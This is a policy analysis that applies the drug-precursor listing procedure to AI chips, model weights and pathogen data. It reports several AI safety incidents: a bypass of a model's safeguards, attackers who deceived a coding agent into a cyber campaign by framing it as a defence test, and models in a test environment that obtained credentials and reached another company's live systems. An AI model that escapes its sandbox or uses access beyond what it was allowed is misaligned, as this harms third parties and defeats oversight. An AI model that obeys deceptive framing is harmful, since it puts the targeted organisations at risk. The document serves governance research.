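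The facts behind the order are in dispute. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic maintained that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which rival models could find without any bypass. The company had an obvious interest in that account, but outsiders have little evidence to weigh against it because the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence and published none.

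On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. The directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations.

The Article 12 procedure took 517 days to control 4-piperidone. This order took effect in an evening and harmed lawful users just as quickly. Anthropic counted them in the hundreds of millions, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task. Under the Article 12 procedure, the Board would have had to assess that harm before any vote. Because the letter is unpublished, nobody outside government can tell whether officials assessed it. Mayer Brown suggests a better method for next time, in which BIS would settle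 technical criteria and publish an entry in a holding category of its control list, so that every developer knew what was covered.

### Theft, publication and distillation

Weights can leave a developer's control without any export that a licensing office would see. The most familiar way is theft, which is harder to notice than the theft of a chemical. When thieves took 27,000 litres of acetic anhydride in the Netherlands, a tank container was missing. Somebody who copies weights leaves the original in place, so a stock check would not reveal the theft. Any evidence would be in the computer network's logs.

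Publishing weights is deliberate and usually lawful. It also can't be undone, and the developer can no longer monitor what people do with the weights, as the NTIA notes. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report the figures below.

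| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | about 20 |
| Average progress in a simulated 32-step intrusion | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete intrusions in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The gap is wide, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer of those models would meet refusals. Somebody with Kimi K3's weights could remove its refusals, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks even when left in place. The difference in what a criminal could obtain is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the table. Even one complete intrusion in ten attempts matters, because the simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours.

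Distillation is the hardest of the three to describe as diversion, because the weights stay with the developer. The developer sells answers, and a buyer uses them to train a competing model. American developers have accused Chinese companies of doing this with their models.

Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. Developers often use it to make a small, cheap version of their own large model, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

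It is hard to say how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the test with the 41 flaws but never achieved the test's most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. That result is consistent with distillation, because closed models with working safeguards would refuse many of the questions whose answers would teach that skill. It is equally consistent with a developer that did its own work with fewer chips. If American companies blocked distillation for a year and the gap widened sharply, that would be fairly good evidence that distillation had mattered a great deal. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, which is too short to learn anything from.

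Under the definition used here, distillation breaks a contract but is a prohibited end use only if the new model is then trained or used in breach of an international rule. Distillation matters to a control system mainly as a way around the controls. Even if a government guarded a set of weights perfectly, a rival could use distillation to reproduce much of their value in its own model, which it might then publish.

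Developers are better placed than any customs service to notice this, because they can see which accounts send unusual numbers of questions, much as a chemical supplier can see an unusual order. A buyer can respond as traffickers do, by spreading the requests over many accounts and intermediaries.

### Who uses open weights lawfully

A letter on Microsoft's website (2026) argues that the United States needs open-weight models because anyone can inspect them, adapt them and run them on their own equipment. Microsoft has a commercial interest here, since it rents out computers on which customers can do this, but the uses are real. A hospital or bank that is not allowed to send its records to an outside company can run an open model on its own premises. Researchers can examine the weights directly, and a small company can build a product on a model it could not afford to train.

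Good figures on the lawful use of open weights are scarce. A download needs no permit, and people can copy the file onward without telling the developer. When the Board sent out a questionnaire on 4-piperidone, it got few useful answers because governments found almost no lawful users. A similar questionnaire on open weights would also get few, because the users are too many and too scattered for a ministry to count.

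A model's size gives some idea of who uses it. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory, at one byte each, takes 35 80-gigabyte H100s, or about $1 million worth of chips at $30,000 each. The largest open models are therefore used mostly by organisations, or by people who rent the models from them. Smaller open models can run on a single chip.

Controlling weights would also hurt governments without a leading domestic developer. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights to small and middle powers as insurance against losing access to foreign models, and the June shutdown made that advice more persuasive. The French president warned at the time that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The insurance is incomplete because the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies. Beijing could stop those companies from publishing new models,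 though it could not take back copies already downloaded.

Many users could do the same work with a closed model, perhaps better, but a closed model is no substitute for users who need privacy or assurance that nobody can cut off their access.

### Closed weights under Article 12(4)

As with accelerators, the Board cannot apply the test until governments have agreed on something to forbid. If they forbade using any model for autonomous attacks on computer networks, the Board would first ask whether people frequently used closed weights for such attacks.

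In the best-documented case, the attackers apparently did not need the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations in 2025, and breached only a few of them. The attackers presented the operation to the model as a test of defences, and it did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. They had ordinary access to a commercial service, so a control on transfers of weights would not have affected them, and only Anthropic's checks on its customers could have.

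The case for listing closed weights must therefore rest on what could happen after a theft or a careless transfer. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model without any company monitoring that use. The Board accepted fewer incidents for fentanyl precursors because the drug was so potent, and it could reason the same way here. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that an early version of its strongest model found, without help, serious security flaws in all the leading browsers and operating systems. Still, calling a use "frequent" before anyone has observed it would stretch the word further than the Board did with the unseized esters.

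The lawful-use questions are much easier. Hundreds of millions of people use closed models, but very few organisations hold the weights, namely the developers and the cloud companies that run the models for them. A duty that applied only to transfers of the weights would hardly affect customers. The lawful trade in NPP and ANPP was similarly concentrated.

Whether illicit users could substitute open models for closed ones depends on the gap between them. As long as the gap is as wide as the July tests suggest, control over closed weights protects something that criminals cannot download. If the gap closes, the listing would have little purpose, and a sensible board would recommend removing that generation of models. BIS's moving threshold would have removed it automatically, but removal under Article 12 needs 36 votes, so obsolete entries would tend to stay.

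On balance, closed weights above some measured level of dangerous ability would qualify for Table I, provided governments had agreed on the prohibition and were willing to act before a theft. The case for listing them is weaker than the case for listing accelerators on frequency of use, but stronger on the burden to lawful users.

### Open weights under Article 12(4)

Open weights might meet the criterion for the Board's first finding more easily, since anyone can use them unobserved. But this also makes misuse hard to document, because no company has a log to hand over. The July assessment established Kimi K3's capabilities but not how often people use them.

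Model weights would fail the Board's assessment of a listing's likely effects, which covers both lawful use and illicit manufacture. A hospital would delete its copy or apply for permission to keep it, while a criminal would keep the file or get a copy from someone else, in a country outside the agreement if necessary. No chemical in the tables stays available to criminals to the same degree, because traffickers who hoard a precursor eventually use it up.

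Woodward and Rogoyski draw the same lesson from American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. The government classed encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and officials had largely abandoned the controls by 2000. The precedent applies well to published weights but less well to closed ones, because a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, while nobody can reconstruct a leading model's weights without an enormous training run.

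American policy has so far left open weights alone. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models excludes them. Officials told AI companies in August that they were considering extending the scheme, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. In 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models, including how far they lag behind closed ones, and set thresholds for reconsidering its policy. The Board does much the same with its surveillance list, and an AI version of that list would be a reasonable place for open weights.

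### What a notice could still cover

A pre-export notification for a file on a public website could identify the exporter and very little else. The people who will download the file are unknown, there is no quantity to report, and the importing government has no shipment to stop at the border. Even if that government blocked the website, people could still get copies from a neighbour.

When a developer sends closed weights to another firm's data centre abroad, by contrast, it knows which building they are going to and who operates it. The notice could include a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, so that inspectors could later check that a stored copy was the declared one. Changing a single weight produces a different code, so the fingerprint would not help inspectors find disguised copies, and customs officers have the same trouble with designer precursors.

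Governments could also set rules for custody, using the abandoned American rule as a draft. Data centres that held controlled weights would have had to keep them on dedicated devices, vet staff who entered alone, and obtain an outside certificate of their security every year. They would also have had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights, and to route any connection fast enough to leak the whole file within six months through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a 2.8-terabyte file, that threshold is about 180 kilobytes a second, or some 60 pages of plain text. A popular chatbot sends out far more than that, so the speed limit would mainly have protected internal connections, and the security of the public service would have depended on the design of its interface.

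Custody rules would also have to cover the model's own actions, because guards and vetted staff would not prevent an incident like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was sealed, obtained credentials and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The remaining opportunity to control an open-weight model comes before its developer releases the file. The developer could give notice of a planned release, as exporters do of a shipment, and testers could examine the model in the meantime. The British and American institutes published their preliminary results on Kimi K3 seven days after Moonshot's announcement, so a month's notice might be enough for a first assessment. But notice would be of little use unless someone could ask for a delay when the results were bad. Article 12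 provides for no interim controls, and by the time the Commission voted 17 months later, anyone who wanted the file would already have it.

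## Training datasets: the case of biological data

A dataset is as easy to copy as a set of weights, and most of the text that developers use for training is already on public web pages. Pre-export notification would be as little use for that text as for open weights, and listing the text would be pointless because it is so widely available.

A board could not easily list just the dangerous part of a dataset either. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that modern training sets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, in many languages, and that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. A simple description can also catch many documents that a closer check would clear. In their own filtering, they flagged every document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. In the more specialised part of their data, a second program checked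 the content of the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them.

A narrow scientific dataset is easier to define. Someone paid for the experiments, and there may be only one copy to protect until the laboratory shares the results. Biological data is the best case to examine because researchers have proposed levels of access to it and the United States already restricts some transfers.

### Five levels of access

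Bloomfield, Black and colleagues made the proposal in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026. It grew out of the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where geneticists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by an overlapping group (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), says only that the researchers endorsed data controls, which is a weaker commitment.

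The second paper describes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which classify datasets by what an AI model could be expected to learn from them. The name imitates laboratory safety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing covered by the higher levels (the vast majority of biological data) | Open, with optional monitoring |
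| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits that matter for pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits that make human viruses more dangerous | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known strains | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

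At the top two levels, scientists would work in what the proposal calls a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY. Under the proposal, anyone who trained a model on especially hazardous data in this environment could not export the model's weights, so the controls would cover both the data and the model.

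An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the classification rules. The scientist in charge of a project would assign the data a level before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would review the choice by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want deadlines because committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests for genetic data. They also want the rules to bind private laboratories, which many American research rules do not cover.

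This procedure is more careful than Article 12's, which sets no deadline for the Board's assessment and sends appeals to another body of governments. But the criteria are still loose. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research policy for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to follow from an experiment, but use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They expect the Pathogen Data Board to replace it with objective rules about virus families, types of data and quantities, and writing those rules would be most of the work of defining the levels.

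The controls would apply only to newly created data. Data that is already public would stay public.

### The American rule on bulk personal data

The United States already controls some human biological data, mainly to prevent espionage and blackmail. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), in force since 8 April 2025, bars Americans from selling or licensing bulk personal data to buyers in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Contracts with suppliers, employees or investors from those countries are lawful if the American side meets security requirements. However, the rule forbids these contracts, whatever the security measures, if they give access to bulk human genomes or related molecular data.

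The regulation, the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, defines "bulk" by the number of people or devices in the data:

| Kind of data | Threshold (more than) |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Three other kinds of human molecular data | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
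| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

Data still counts toward the threshold if it is encrypted or has had names removed. The rule adds up all transfers between the same two parties over twelve months, so a seller cannot avoid it by splitting one large order into small ones. A buyer could still get just under the threshold from each of several sellers, as traffickers do with chemicals. The rule forbids deliberate evasion, but a seller who did not know about the other orders would have no reason to suspect it.

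An American who sells such data to a buyer in any other foreign country must include a contract term forbidding resale to the six countries, and must report a known or suspected breach within 14 days. This is a sensible precaution because a customer can copy the data. The reporting duty resembles the Article 12 duty to report suspicious orders, except that it continues after the sale.

An example in the rule extends it to some AI models. If a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, and knows or should know that users can make it reproduce them, licensing the chatbot to a Chinese customer counts as a forbidden transfer of the data. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) had complained that the presidential order behind the rule did not extend to models. They argue that export controls on AI should focus on training data, above all personal data that armies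 could use for surveillance and targeting, because computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. The example partly addresses their complaint, but it does not cover models that learned from the records but cannot reproduce them.

The rule covers almost none of the data in the five-level proposal. It excludes pathogen data embedded in human datasets, data that does not relate to an individual, and anything in an unrestricted public repository. It also does not apply when a scientist shares human genomes with a Chinese co-author without payment, but it would apply if a grant from a Chinese university required the same sharing.

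Counting the people in a dataset also makes less sense for virus data. The harm from leaked personal records grows roughly with the number of people in them, but a small set of measurements on one virus could matter more than a million routine sequences.

### Does leaving data out limit a model?

Controlling a dataset is pointless if a model can learn the same capabilities without it. To test whether models need such data, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). One model received all the text. For the others, they removed text related to biological threats, which made up 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 5 or 9 percent in a shorter final phase, depending on the filter. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation.

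The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

The filtered models resisted relearning the missing information through further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added only after training could withstand. But a filtered model could still use the missing facts when given a document containing them. This is a serious limit now that many models can search the web, so filtering works best for information that is also hard to find.

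The test measured whether models knew certain facts, which is very different from being able to help design a pathogen. The models were also tiny by current standards, since Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give some reason to think filtering would work better on larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in, trained models across a hundredfold range of scale, and found that the effect grew with scale. In medicine, their largest filtered models performed about as well as ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

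Developers of biological models have deliberately left viral data out of training. Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its training data contained no viral proteins. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that Evo 2, a genome model, was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers excluded viruses that can infect human cells, and its predictions about those viruses were poor.

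Here later training did bring back some of the ability. Several members of Bloomfield's group trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data it had lacked, and it then made better predictions about human viruses that were in neither training set. They report a comparison only with the original Evo 2, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability returned. Measuring that would require a comparison with a model that had the data from the start.

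The two results are hard to compare because one test measured knowledge of facts expressed in words and the other measured predictions about sequences. But both suggest that the supply of suitable data matters a great deal. Viral sequences are available in a standard form from public databases. The specialised text and test questions that O'Brien's team used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and the team suspects that anyone trying to undo the filtering will be held back more by a lack of good data than by a lack of computing power. If one developer leaves out public data, the next can put it back.

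The five levels also rest on the assumption that the most dangerous abilities require functional data, which are measurements of what a virus does rather than its genetic sequence. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and that their levels would need revision if models could generalise well enough from sequences. In that case, the controls would cover the wrong data.

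### Who relies on open biological data

Nobody has good figures on the lawful use of open sequence databases, because people can download sequences without giving a reason. The amount of public data is easier to measure. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of viral genomes, started from 273,974 viral taxonomic entries in two American public databases and ended with 58,314 high-quality samples.

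Biological data has important uses in public health. The WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics and for tracking drug-resistant microbes, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, has built a database to help it prepare for an unknown future disease, as *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* reports. *A New Paradigm for Threat Agnostic Biodetection* argues that a system in which each country kept its own data would have only a small fraction of the value of a global one, because diseases travel so quickly.

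Precaution already hinders virologists. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model trained on viral data, says that technical and biosafety problems have held back the use of models such as Evo and ESM in virology. A model with little information about human viruses is of little use in developing vaccines against them.

Supporters of data levels reply that the levels would restrict very little. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, gives an estimate of 1 percent of biological data. This estimate measures the extent of the restriction but not the importance of the data, which Article 12(4) treats separately. The 1 percent is data about pathogens, so it includes much of what public health agencies would most want in an emergency.

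The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), whose author otherwise admires the proposal, points out that open access matters most when the case for restriction is strongest. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exception helps only after someone has recognised the outbreak, and laboratories may need to share data to do that. Data released during an emergency also stays public after the emergency ends.

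Some scientists object to the whole approach. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites critics who warn that restrictions could slow research and damage international cooperation. Others doubt that withholding pathogen data would achieve much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Leaving data out clearly made a difference in Evo 2 and ESM3, which counts against the strongest form of this second objection. These results do not refute the weaker objection that a determined person could find enough data elsewhere.

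Secure environments are expensive too, particularly when they need enough chips to train a large model. The proposal asks Congress to pay for a shared one so that small laboratories can comply. Data controls may also hinder research. Researchers interviewed before the Department of Justice finished the American bulk-data rule expected delays while institutions built secure systems and worked out what the rule covered, and one thought the burden would limit collaboration with the countries concerned.

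Controlled access could also make some data easier to use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes it partly because American biological data is scattered among institutions in incompatible forms. A laboratory that now shares nothing might share its data with accredited users. But for data already in an open database, any control makes access harder for honest users.

### Biological data under Article 12(4)

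Unlike with the other AI inputs, a treaty already prohibits the weapons that biological data could help develop. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop biological weapons and requires them to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. Using an AI model to develop such a weapon would breach the convention, even though the text does not mention AI. The Board could therefore base its finding of serious harm on a treaty, as it does for drugs.

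Lawful users of pathogen data have few substitutes for it, because somebody who tracks a virus needs data on that virus. The developer of a general chatbot could probably do without pathogen data, given that O'Brien's models lost little performance in other subjects.

Listing public data would not stop illicit users, for the same reason that listing open weights would not. Newly created functional data is a better candidate because few institutions produce it and a newcomer would need money and skill to reproduce it. Ephedrine was vulnerable to a cut in supply for similar reasons. The advantage of new data may not last, since Pannu and colleagues expect automated laboratories to generate a growing share of the data.

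On these criteria, existing public databases and level 1 data belong in neither table. Level 1 sequences have very wide lawful use, and a criminal could substitute older public ones. New functional data at levels 3 and 4 would be a reasonable candidate for Table I, because its holders could give notice of a transfer to a named institution. But the Board would also have to find that people frequently use the data for a prohibited purpose, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite no case of this.

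### Frequent use before any harm

The Board has already stretched the meaning of "frequently" twice, for the fentanyl precursors and for the unseized esters, but neither argument applies to pathogen data. There are no incidents to count, however potent the product, and no similar dataset in illicit use from which to extend the finding.

The requirement of frequent use suits drugs because their harm builds up gradually. If the Board waits another year for evidence, people die who might have lived, but the Board learns from the delay and can still act. With biological data, the first clear evidence of misuse might be a pandemic, in which case the requirement would allow action only after most of the damage was done.

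American officials avoided this problem in the bulk-data rule. The Department of Justice had to determine only that a class of transactions posed an unacceptable risk because it "may enable access" by the six countries. It did not have to show that anybody had misused genomes often, or at all. A government can justify that standard for its own citizens' records, but it would be far too easy to meet as a worldwide test for scientific data, because almost any dataset may enable some misuse. A government could also use the test to keep commercially valuable research from competitors.

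A better compromise is to rely on evidence of what a dataset adds to a model. Researchers can train one model with the data and another without it, then compare them on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ability. Under its guidelines, the Board already considers how easily a chemist can convert a precursor, and this comparison would be the equivalent for data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for such comparisons and describe their levels as hypotheses to test. A large difference would be a reason to control the data before anyone misused it, and a negligible one would be a reason to leave it open, even if its subject is alarming.

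This would still be a precaution, because a measured ability is not a crime and the choice of proxy could introduce error. Governments would have to openly amend the test in Article 12(4) to allow it, since an honest board applying the current test would have to report that even level 4 data does not qualify.

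## A draft two-table list and a scientific board for AI inputs

The draft list below assumes that governments have agreed which kinds of AI training or use to forbid, and have amended the Article 12(4) test so that a measured dangerous ability can count in place of frequent misuse. Without the amendment, only accelerators would have much chance of being listed, and only after somebody had attempted a few forbidden training runs.

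| Item | Definition | Placement | Main duties | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading data-centre accelerators | Total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 | Table I | Pre-export notification on request, with serial numbers; records of every resale | Gaming chips |
| Weaker data-centre accelerators | TPP from 1,600 up to 4,800 | Table II | Sales records; reports of suspicious orders | Gaming chips; chips no longer in production; buyers of fewer than 100 a year |
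| Closed model weights | A score above a set level on published tests of dangerous ability; includes fine-tuned and compressed versions | Table I | Notice of each transfer abroad, with the file's fingerprint; custody rules; prompt reports of theft | Customers who only use the model through a service |
| New functional data on dangerous human viruses | Biosecurity Data Levels 3 and 4 | Table I | Notice of each transfer to a named institution; use in a secure environment | Data already public; pathogens causing a significant outbreak |
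| Open model weights | The same tests as for closed weights | Surveillance list | None; developers may give notice before release | – |
| New data on pandemic traits in animal viruses | Biosecurity Data Level 2 | Surveillance list | None; institutions may agree to share only with accredited users | Data already public |

Items in either table would also carry the general Article 12 duties, such as labelling and record-keeping. The list does not include ordinary training text or rented computing power, a service that governments would have to cover through domestic reporting rules.

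Table II lists only weaker chips, the obvious substitute for the leading ones, because the assessments put everything else worth listing in Table I. By TPP, it takes nearly seven H20s to match an H100, so a training run that needs 16,000 H100s for six months would need about 107,000 H20s, and more in practice because linking so many chips wastes some of their computing power. An order of that size would stand out in the seller's own records, so notices for every ordinary shipment of weaker chips would add little.

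### Numbers in place of names

American export rules define chips by performance, and a list of AI products would have to do the same. A chemical such as 4-piperidone can be listed by name because it is the same molecule whoever makes it, but "H100" is a brand name that its manufacturer could put on a faster chip.

When the European Commission consulted industry on its precursor proposal, companies asked for "clear and univocal identification" of banned substances. To give companies names to look up, an AI board could publish an index of the products that meet each definition and update it every month. The definition would remain binding, so a chip that met it would be covered even if it launched the day after an update.

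Performance is harder to measure for weights than for chips. A model's score depends on how hard the testers try and which tools they give it. A file that falls below the threshold in March could exceed it in September, with its weights unchanged, because somebody has found a better way to use the model. Chemists can calculate the most drug that a kilogram of precursor could ever yield, whatever method is used, but nobody can calculate such a limit for a model. The board would therefore have to publish its test method with each threshold and retest models that came close.

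The thresholds would also have to move, and experts disagree about the direction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the common training threshold of 10²⁶ operations as meant to rise, so that it catches only a few of the largest models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for an expert panel to revise such limits because developers keep learning to reach the same ability with fewer operations, which implies lowering them. Governments would have to decide whether to spare lawful developers by raising the threshold or keep the same abilities under control by lowering it, and measurement cannot settle that choice.

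Once governments have chosen an aim, though, the board can calculate the Table I line. Suppose they forbid uninspected training runs of 10²⁶ operations, and decide that completing one within a year on chips below the line should take at least 25,000 of them. A single H100 would need about 8,000 years for such a run, so finishing in one year would take about 8,000 H100s. Each of the 25,000 chips could therefore have at most 0.32 of an H100's performance, which puts the line at 0.32 × 15,800, or a TPP of about 5,000. This is close to the American figure in the draft list. If developers later needed only half as many operations to reach the same ability and governments halved the limit, the line would fall to about 2,500, again just above the H20's 2,368.

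The board could make such changes every year without a vote, unless a third of governments objected within, say, 60 days. INCB already revises its surveillance list on its own, and Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can update the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. Governments would need the right to object because a small change in a threshold could open or close a market worth billions of dollars.

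### Three scientific panels that already exist

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, and no more than two may share a nationality. They write an annual report that analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The panel does not set rules, and its findings do not need UN approval.

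The EU's panel is closer to enforcement. It supports the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that applies the AI Act to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it.

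The third panel belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the panel advises the director-general, including on governments' proposals to change the treaty's annex on chemicals. Its role is the closest of the three to advising on a list of controlled goods.

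| | INCB | UN panel on AI | EU scientific panel | OPCW advisory board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 13 | 40 | 60 | 25 |
| Who appoints them | UN Economic and Social Council | UN General Assembly | European Commission | Director-general, from governments' nominees |
| Term | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Main task | Assess precursors and monitor compliance | Report on research every year | Advise on enforcing the AI Act | Advise on science relevant to the treaty |
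| Legal force | Binding on scientific matters | None | The AI Office must consider an alert but may close it | None |

Only INCB's findings limit what governments may properly argue when they vote. The UN panel would be the natural body to turn into an AI board, since it already has members from every region, but its role would change drastically. Governments appointed its members to summarise research, and might have chosen different people if the panel's findings could determine which chips a company may ship without notice.

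### Members and data

An AI board of about 20 members could cover chip design, model testing, computer security, biology and the economics of trade, and still be small enough to finish an assessment. Members could serve three-year terms, renewable once, as at the OPCW. The EU appoints one expert to lead a particular task and two to contribute, which would suit a board whose members each understand only part of the list.

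It would be harder to keep the board independent of industry than in drug control. EU panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. The OPCW, by contrast, may appoint people from chemical companies and defence organisations if they disclose anything that might affect their impartiality. The EU's rule is safer for a board with binding findings, but a handful of companies hold much of the knowledge about the newest chips and models. Their engineers could give evidence and join working groups without a vote.

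State interests can be a problem too. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Ukraine objected that Russia's nominee helped manage a large state-owned bank, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Disclosure rules would reveal such a connection, but someone would still have to decide whether it disqualifies the candidate. The board could hardly judge its own members, so an outside ethics committee should decide.

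Access to data matters more than the number of seats. INCB depends on what governments send, and many send nothing. The UN panel is tasked with analysing existing research. On the EU panel, by contrast, the expert leading a task can request a company's documents if a third of the members (20 out of 60) agree. The AI Office weighs the request against trade secrets and may refuse, with reasons. If it agrees, only the experts assigned to the task can see the documents, for a limited time.

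An AI board could use the same steps, except that a government refusing a request would have to publish its reasons. The board would need chip makers' sales by serial number, data centres' figures for their largest customers, and the chance to test closed models in a secure room before release. A company might fear that a board member would pass its secrets to a rival country. Narrow, logged access would reduce that risk but not remove it, and some governments would probably refuse for this reason alone.

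### Which questions the board would decide

Performance is the clearest case of a scientific matter. The board can establish how many operations a chip performs, or how far a model with its safeguards switched off gets in a simulated intrusion. It can also assess substitutes, for example how many weaker chips a forbidden training run would take, or how an open model compares with a closed one on the same test.

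Observed diversion is also a factual matter if the board counts chips missing from their declared locations and reports how thorough the searches were. INCB's warning about seizures applies here, because a country that inspects more data centres will find more missing chips.

The effect on lawful users is partly measurable. The EU introduced controls on nine drug precursors in April 2026, after the first assessments by its drugs agency. EUDA (2026) explains that these assessments also examine the potential impact on the chemical and pharmaceutical industries and on research. An AI board could likewise estimate how many weeks a notice would add to a delivery and what the delay would cost a hospital or a film studio.

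Governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable. The board might find that a model gives a trained biologist a certain amount of help with a dangerous task, but whether that help justifies restricting everyone who works with the model is a question of values, and biologists and engineers have no special authority on it. Governments could also weigh national advantage, but a delegate who votes against an entry to protect the country's chip industry should have to state that reason.

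A board would often have to forecast how soon an open model will match a closed one, since a listing is pointless if that will take only three months. Such forecasts draw on evidence, but honest experts could differ by a year or more. The treaty should therefore make findings about existing products binding and treat forecasts as advice, with dissenting views attached. The OPCW's board already records minority views when it cannot reach consensus.

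### Seventeen months at the speed of computing

The most recent listing of fentanyl precursors took 517 days, or 1.42 years. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about 3.7-fold (2.5^1.42) in that time.

Accelerators last for years, so the more worrying figure is how much computing power buyers could acquire while governments deliberated. If sales grow at a steady rate, the total ever sold grows by the same factor as quarterly sales. When the listing took effect, about 73 percent (1 − 1/3.7) of all the computing power ever sold would therefore have reached buyers after the original notification. The table compares that share with the shares under two faster procedures.

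| Procedure | Days | Growth in quarterly sales | Share of all computing power sold during the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As for 4-piperidone | 517 | 3.7-fold | 73% |
| Same assessment, then 30 days to a vote, 7 to the notice and 30 to legal force | 208 | 1.7-fold | 41% |
| Provisional control as soon as governments receive the proposal | 29 | 1.1-fold | 7% |

The calculation leaves out chips that wear out and assumes that buyers do not rush. They probably would, since they could learn exactly what to buy from the public notification. A performance definition would at least cover chips designed during those months. Governments could also require owners to declare chips they already had, which is impossible with a solvent that a factory has used up.

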